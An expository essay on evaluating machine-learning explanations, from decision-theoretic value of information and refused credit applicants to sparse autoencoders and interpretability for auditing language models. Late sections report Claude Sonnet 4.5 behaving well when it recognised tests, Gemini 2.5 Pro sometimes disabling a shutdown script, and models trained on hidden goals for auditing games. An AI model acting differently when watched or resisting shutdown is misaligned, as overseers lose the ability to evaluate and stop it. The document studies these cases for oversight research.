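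### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that researchers mostly relied on a feeling that they would know an interpretable model when they saw one. A researcher might declare that short decision trees were interpretable and then present a better way to build them, without asking anybody to read one. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, according to how close each comes to the real use. For loan refusals, the levels might look like this:

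| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people who need the explanation, doing the real task or part of it | Refused applicants receive different letters, and researchers record who later gets a loan |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people, doing a simpler task | Volunteers read a letter and predict how the model would treat a changed application |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the features that each letter mentions |

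In many human-grounded tests, people simulate the model. In forward simulation, a participant sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, she works out what change would produce a different output. Someone who passes has understood something about the model, but a loan applicant could pass and still not get a loan because she can't make the change she identified.

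Distances, counts of changed features and most measures of faithfulness belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such proxies once experiments with people have shown that they track what people need. To find out which ones do, they suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and each cell recording how well the method worked. Researchers could then look for patterns. They might find, for example, that a doctor at a bedside and a moderator of social media posts need similar explanations because both must judge a single case quickly. Each cell would require an experiment in a real setting. Choudhury and colleagues' interviews about imaginary loan refusals would not qualify because the participants were not applying for loans.

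### What an explanation is worth for a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025, revised 2026) propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves people's choices, as in Harding and colleagues' account of the thatched roof. Their method starts from a decision task, which has four parts: the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world, a utility that scores each action in each state, and the probability of each state before the person learns anything.

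In their main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy for a patient. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not ordering one scores *ε*, a fixed number between 0 and 1, because without a biopsy nobody learns whether the patient has the disease. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy has an expected score of *p*, so the physician should order one when *p* is greater than *ε*.

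A signal is anything she can observe before deciding, such as an X-ray. Its value is the difference it makes to an ideal agent, who knows how often each signal goes with each state and always picks the best action:

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)]

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*))

Value of information = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅)

Here *V* is the signal, *v* is one value of it, *a* is an action, *s* is the state and *u* is the utility. *R*(*V*) is the average score of an ideal agent who sees the signal, and *R*(∅) is the average score of one who doesn't see it and so must treat everyone the same.

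Suppose *ε* is 0.5 and 35 of 100 patients have the disease. A physician with no information about individual patients does best by ordering no biopsies, which scores 0.5. Ordering a biopsy for everyone would score 0.35. Now suppose X-rays show a shadow in 40 patients, 32 of whom are ill, and no shadow in the other 60, three of whom are ill. The ideal physician orders biopsies for the 40 and scores (32 + 60 × 0.5)/100 = 0.62. The X-rays therefore raise the best possible score by 0.12.

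Guo and colleagues use this calculation to define three values of an explanation. In the invented example, suppose that real physicians without an explanation order 30 biopsies and find the disease in 20 patients. Their score is (20 + 70 × 0.5)/100 = 0.55. With an explanation of the model's prediction, they order 36 biopsies and find the disease in 26 patients, which raises their score to (26 + 64 × 0.5)/100 = 0.58.

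| Value | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Ideal use of all the features with ideal use of none | 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 |
| Human-complementary | Ideal use of all the features with ideal use of people's unaided decisions | 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07 |
| Behavioural | People who have the explanation with people who don't | 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03 |

The theoretical value measures how much anyone could gain by telling one patient from another, regardless of the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and researchers can skip the experiment. The human-complementary value subtracts what people already achieve. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment in which some people receive the explanation and others don't. A gain of 0.03 is over two fifths of the 0.07 that was available here, though it looks small by itself.

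The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretical value, when people without the explanation do worse than they would if they ignored the evidence and made the same decision for everyone. Guo and colleagues regard that as a sign that the task was badly designed, because telling participants how common the disease is could have improved their decisions.

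They estimated the first two values from hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was heart dysfunction, which they identified from blood tests. With *ε* at 0.5, the theoretical value was about 0.12, a quarter of the score without any information. They also compared four explanations of a model that predicted the disease: SHAP, LIME, the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the most similar patient with the opposite prediction. On their own, the two examples gave an ideal agent more information about who was ill than SHAP or LIME did, but all four explanations gave much less than the full features.

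Guo and colleagues reconstructed the decisions in this demonstration by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, and no physicians took part. The human-complementary value was again about 0.12, so the reconstructed decisions revealed little about who was ill. This may reflect the crude rule more than the radiologists' skill. The demonstration therefore shows how to do the calculation, but not whether any of the four explanations would help a physician.

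### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation and an applicant does

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation:

1. The method computes the explanation from the features and the prediction.
2. The ideal agent has both, and knows how every combination of them relates to the disease.
3. The explanation therefore never changes what she believes about the patient.
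4. If her beliefs stay the same, so does her best action.

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from another signal can never be more useful for making decisions than the original. If the agent has all the model's inputs, even the prediction adds nothing, because she could make the best possible prediction herself.

Anyone who gives physicians an explanation is relying on the fact that real physicians are not ideal agents. Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help. Some people extract only part of the information in an X-ray, and may find a heatmap easier to use than the image. Others hold accurate beliefs but choose badly, perhaps because they lack time, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the model's prediction.

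Unlike the physician, who wants to know about the patient, a refused applicant wants to know about the model. She would benefit from an explanation even if she reasoned perfectly, because many models would have refused her, and she can't work out how this one behaves from only her own features and the refusal.

Suppose the applicant in the running example thinks the lender is equally likely to use the original scorecard or the retrained one. Raising her income to $60,000 in her present job would get her approved only on the original. Staying three and a half more years at her present salary would get her approved only on the retrained one, since she would have 95 points on the original. However well she reasons, she has a 50% chance of picking the right plan. If the lender truthfully tells her in a letter which change she needs, her chance rises to 100%. If the loan is worth 1 to her and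 the plans are equally hard, the letter is worth 0.5.

The first step of the proof fails here, because the letter depends on the lender's scorecard as well as on her features and the refusal. Guo and colleagues reach a related conclusion about "uninformed agents", who know nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes are related. They have no basis for judging an explanation, so it can help them only if it directly contains the fact they need. A counterfactual contains such a fact because it gives an income that would have been enough, whereas a list of SHAP values provides one only if the reader already knows how the model turns those values into decisions.

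### What experiments have found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people working with the system. The experiments produced 370 results, which Guo and colleagues describe as 370 studies. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every result in standard deviations so that they could compare accuracy in one experiment with errors in another.

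People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI system explained its output made no significant difference to either result.

In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone, the AI system was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the system again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the system. On average, explanations did not give other people that ability, although they were supposed to.

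This is strong evidence against assuming that explanations help, but weaker evidence that they can't. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two groups differed in many other ways. The average also combines good and bad explanations, and the AI systems predate mid-2023. In over 95% of the cases, a person received the AI system's advice and then made the final decision, as a loan officer might. We can therefore infer little from the result about refused applicants, who don't decide whether to lend.

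People may also need practice before an explanation helps them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants usually never found out the right answers. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but when they also received feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

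Only 24 of the results combined explanations with feedback, and the plausible range for that group, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero, so the gain may not be real. The difference between the two groups is better supported, but none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so another difference between the studies could account for it. If feedback does matter, credit is a difficult setting for explanations. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. An applicant finds out whether she understood her letter only when she applies again.

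Guo and colleagues used their framework to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of correct answers.

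| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of the words that mattered to the model | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to 0.01 | All between −0.01 and 0.02 |
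| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 | All between −0.03 and 0.01 |

The real heatmap produced a gain of 0.10, or ten more correct answers in every hundred, but a heatmap of random words produced a gain of 0.07. Random highlights carry no information about the model or the review, so most of the gain may come from something other than the content of the explanation. Perhaps highlighting made people read more carefully or take the AI system more seriously. The content of the real heatmap accounts for at most the remaining 0.03, and the intervals overlap so much that even this difference is uncertain. Without the random heatmap for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole 0.10 to the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined meaningless highlights that improve people's decisions, and this result is close to a real case.

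The framework helps explain why the results differed so much between tasks. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews unaided, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so they had much to gain. In the sentiment tasks, most readers could already tell from the text whether a reviewer liked a book, so the explanations added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues, who did this calculation after the results were known, argue that researchers who had done it first would have expected the explanations to fail. Predicting the results of several new experiments in advance would be a stronger test.

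### What refused applicants do

Barocas and colleagues called for research on how people respond to explanations, and pointed to Malte Ziewitz and Ranjit Singh, who had spent several years studying people trying to repair their credit.

*Critical companionship* (Ziewitz and Singh, 2021) describes how to do such research. Automated scores operate in the background long before they matter to anyone, so people may hardly be aware of them, and scoring is hard to separate from the rest of their lives. People also keep learning about their scores during the study. Ziewitz and Singh therefore recommend that a researcher accompany someone over time and pay attention to how the researcher's inquiry and the person's own inquiry affect each other.

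This method can reveal things an outsider would never think to ask about. But an applicant accompanied by a researcher probably learns things that other applicants don't. The paper also does not compare one kind of explanation with another, so a lender can't use it to decide whether to send principal reasons or a counterfactual.

Research on credit scores offers some indirect evidence. *New paper sheds light on mothers with low incomes' views on credit*, from the University of Wisconsin's La Follette School, summarises a study that combined national survey data with interviews of 72 mothers. The mothers knew a good deal about credit scoring, accepted it as legitimate and tried to work within it. This suggests that many applicants would try to follow a lender's advice, so bad advice would do more harm.

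Some evidence suggests that people sometimes follow such messages too far. For *Crossed wires*, the Centre for Responsible Credit interviewed thirty people in the UK on low to median incomes. Some were so sensitive to their credit scores that they may have put credit repayments ahead of household bills and other essentials. This is an example of the kind of harm Barocas and colleagues had in mind when they worried that explanations ignore the rest of a person's life. But the interviews concerned messages about scores in general, not letters explaining a refusal, and thirty people are too few to show how common the problem is.

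Other applicants turn to someone else for help, or try to correct their records and fail. The New Republic, in *The Big, Empty Promises of the Ballooning Credit-Repair Industry*, describes a credit-repair customer who never understood how the service worked. The CFPB had sued some of the largest credit-repair companies, alleging that they charged unlawful advance fees, in a scheme that took billions of dollars from some four million people. ProPublica reports that since January 2025 more than 2.7 million complaints to the CFPB about credit reports have gone without relief. The agency blames a flood of submissions from bots and credit-repair firms, so the number of genuine complaints is unknown. But an explanation that reveals an error is of little use to an applicant who can't get it corrected.

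None of this research randomly assigned refused applicants to different explanations and followed them until they applied again. In the experiments on recourse, people rated imaginary plans or chose between them. So there is no direct evidence on whether counterfactuals help people get credit more often than principal reasons do, or whether either helps more than a refusal with no explanation.

A large lender could run an experiment in which half of its rejection notices also include a counterfactual or a list of routes to credit. It could not legally compare the usual notice with silence, because Regulation B entitles every rejected applicant to the principal reasons. Suppose that 20% of people who receive the usual notice get credit within a year, and the lender hopes that the fuller notice would raise this to 25%. It would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of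 detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Choosing the utility would be harder than finding the people. If the lender counted only approvals, the best letter might be one that led people to open a second card they never use. If it also counted defaults, it would catch people who got a loan they couldn't repay, but not those who had stopped paying the gas bill to raise their score. The researchers would have to ask applicants about their other debts and bills, and whether the letter led them to give up something they wanted more than the loan.

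### Explaining language models to auditors

Developers and auditors of large language models are another audience for explanations. They have to decide whether a model is safe to release, for example, or work out why it behaves badly. A language model answers a question by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers, and these lists mean nothing to a person who reads them.

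A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that translates each list into a form people may be able to read. It has a large stock of patterns, called latents, often tens of thousands of them, and it tries to rebuild the activations by adding together only a few. Researchers train it to minimise a loss such as

|*h* − (*b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ*)|² + *λ* × (number of *zᵢ* above zero)

where *h* is the list of activations, *dᵢ* is the pattern for latent *i*, *zᵢ* is how strongly that latent is active, and *b* is a constant. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many latents. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and give it a label, such as "question marks". They hope that a short list of labels will show what the model is representing when it reads a text, much as a short list of features is supposed to show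 an applicant why a lender refused her.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues measured how much such a list helps an auditor. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the comment, the continuation, and descriptions of one to five of the most important latents, then had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

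One or two latents made no difference to accuracy. Three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04. The first three would have given an ideal agent nearly all of the possible gain, so the auditor left much of the available information unused.

The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person. The same model wrote the descriptions of the latents, and it may use its own descriptions more easily than a person would. The instructions also differed slightly, since only the version with latents gave Qwen the role of security analyst. This probably does not explain the gain, because Qwen had the same role when given a single latent and did no better.

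A real auditor could also judge a model from more than one continuation. If she is right 60% of the time about a single text, and her errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts from the same model would be right about 98% of the time without any latents. A gain of 0.04 on one text matters most when she has few texts, or when the model rarely shows the behaviour she is looking for.

Auditors, like the loan applicant, ask about the model itself. Two models can give the same answer to a prompt for different internal reasons, so an explanation based on a model's activations can contain facts that even an ideal agent could not infer from the prompt and the answer. Guo and colleagues assume in their upper limit that an explanation adds no information beyond the inputs and outputs, so the limit may understate what a good explanation could achieve in an audit.

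### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

By 2025 researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders for years, and had mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of latents. Nobody knew how well this functionally grounded measure predicted usefulness. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a practical task on which sparse autoencoders would beat simpler methods.

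They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The hard part was recognising these requests in unfamiliar forms. Some test prompts used new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Others contained a dangerous request but asked for something harmless, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a detector built from a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would rely on a few meaningful concepts rather than accidental patterns in the examples.

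They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could properly separate even the training examples. A detector with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This experiment measured how well a detector could use the latents, not whether reading them would help a person understand the model better. It is therefore fair evidence against using autoencoders as detectors, but only indirect evidence against using them as explanations. The one success came from people reading the latents. While inspecting those that best separated the two kinds of prompt, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for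 punctuation. They corrected the data, which probably also made the linear probe more reliable.

Even this success may not have required an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also uncover such accidental patterns and poor-quality data. They add in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations may be a poor guide to how well it performs on the tasks people care about.

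Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority, but they were cautious about what their results showed. A method may fail because it is bad or because the task did not suit it, and success on a hand-picked task may not carry over to others. They were more worried by the shortage of clear successes across many projects, since a real breakthrough should have made some easy to find.

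### Whether tasks are the right test

In December 2025 the same team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend that researchers choose a real goal, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers, and then a proxy task that lets them measure progress toward that goal on today's models. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, including just reading what the model writes.

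One of their examples shows how work on a model's internals can change an auditor's conclusion. When the AI company Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, subtracted it, and ran the tests again. The rate rose to about 8%. Without this step, the 0% rate would have given the auditors a false reason for confidence. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

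Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction to put first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The developers needed only the simplest explanation to know what to do, and they could check it by changing the prompt.

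Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a method can succeed at a proxy task without achieving the real goal. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test and miss a model that plans its deception carefully. A lender that counted only approvals would have the same problem. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to keep looking for ways in which the task could fail to reflect the goal, and to change the task when it does.

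Critics object that the most valuable understanding serves no task that people can name in advance. In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, one researcher asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, describes basic interpretability as a slow bet that understanding neural networks will prove useful in ways nobody can yet specify. On this view, a researcher who must show a gain on a present task will choose questions that today's tasks already raise.

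Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true, and they want part of the field to do basic research. But they argue that more researchers already follow their curiosity than the results justify, and that people can spend months on an elegant idea without learning whether it is right. They suggest exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight helps. Researchers don't need to have the task in mind when they start. The task can also be a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong, so the proposal covers much of basic science.

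Decision theory also gives a partial answer to the critics. Under Blackwell's theory, an explanation that is at least as informative as another about some fact is at least as valuable to an ideal agent for every decision that depends on that fact, including decisions nobody has thought of. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a model was trained on toxic text, Guo and colleagues show that a researcher can check this by comparing the two explanations at every level of confidence at which someone might act. A researcher could therefore show that a method has general value without guessing its future uses, but would still have to name the fact, and the critics' best examples are discoveries that gave people new facts to ask about.

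Doshi-Velez and Kim's account of why people need explanations strengthens the objection. They argue that people need an explanation when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, for instance because they cannot list every way it might be unsafe or unfair. Nobody needs an explanation of a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because people know what it should do and can check that it does it. A test with a fixed utility requires a full specification of what people want, so the value of explanations is easiest to measure on problems like letter sorting, where people have the least need for them.

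Auditing games get around part of this difficulty. In one that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then asked other researchers to discover it. The organisers can score the answers because they know the goal, while the auditors have to search without knowing what they are looking for, as they would with a real model. Someone could test explanations for applicants in a similar way, by planting an error or an unlawful rule in a credit model and counting how many people find grounds to complain. Methods do well in these games if they reveal unexpected things, which a detector trained on labelled examples cannot do. But the organisers can only hide faults they have thought of, and a fault that arises in ordinary training may be harder to recognise, even when an auditor sees it.
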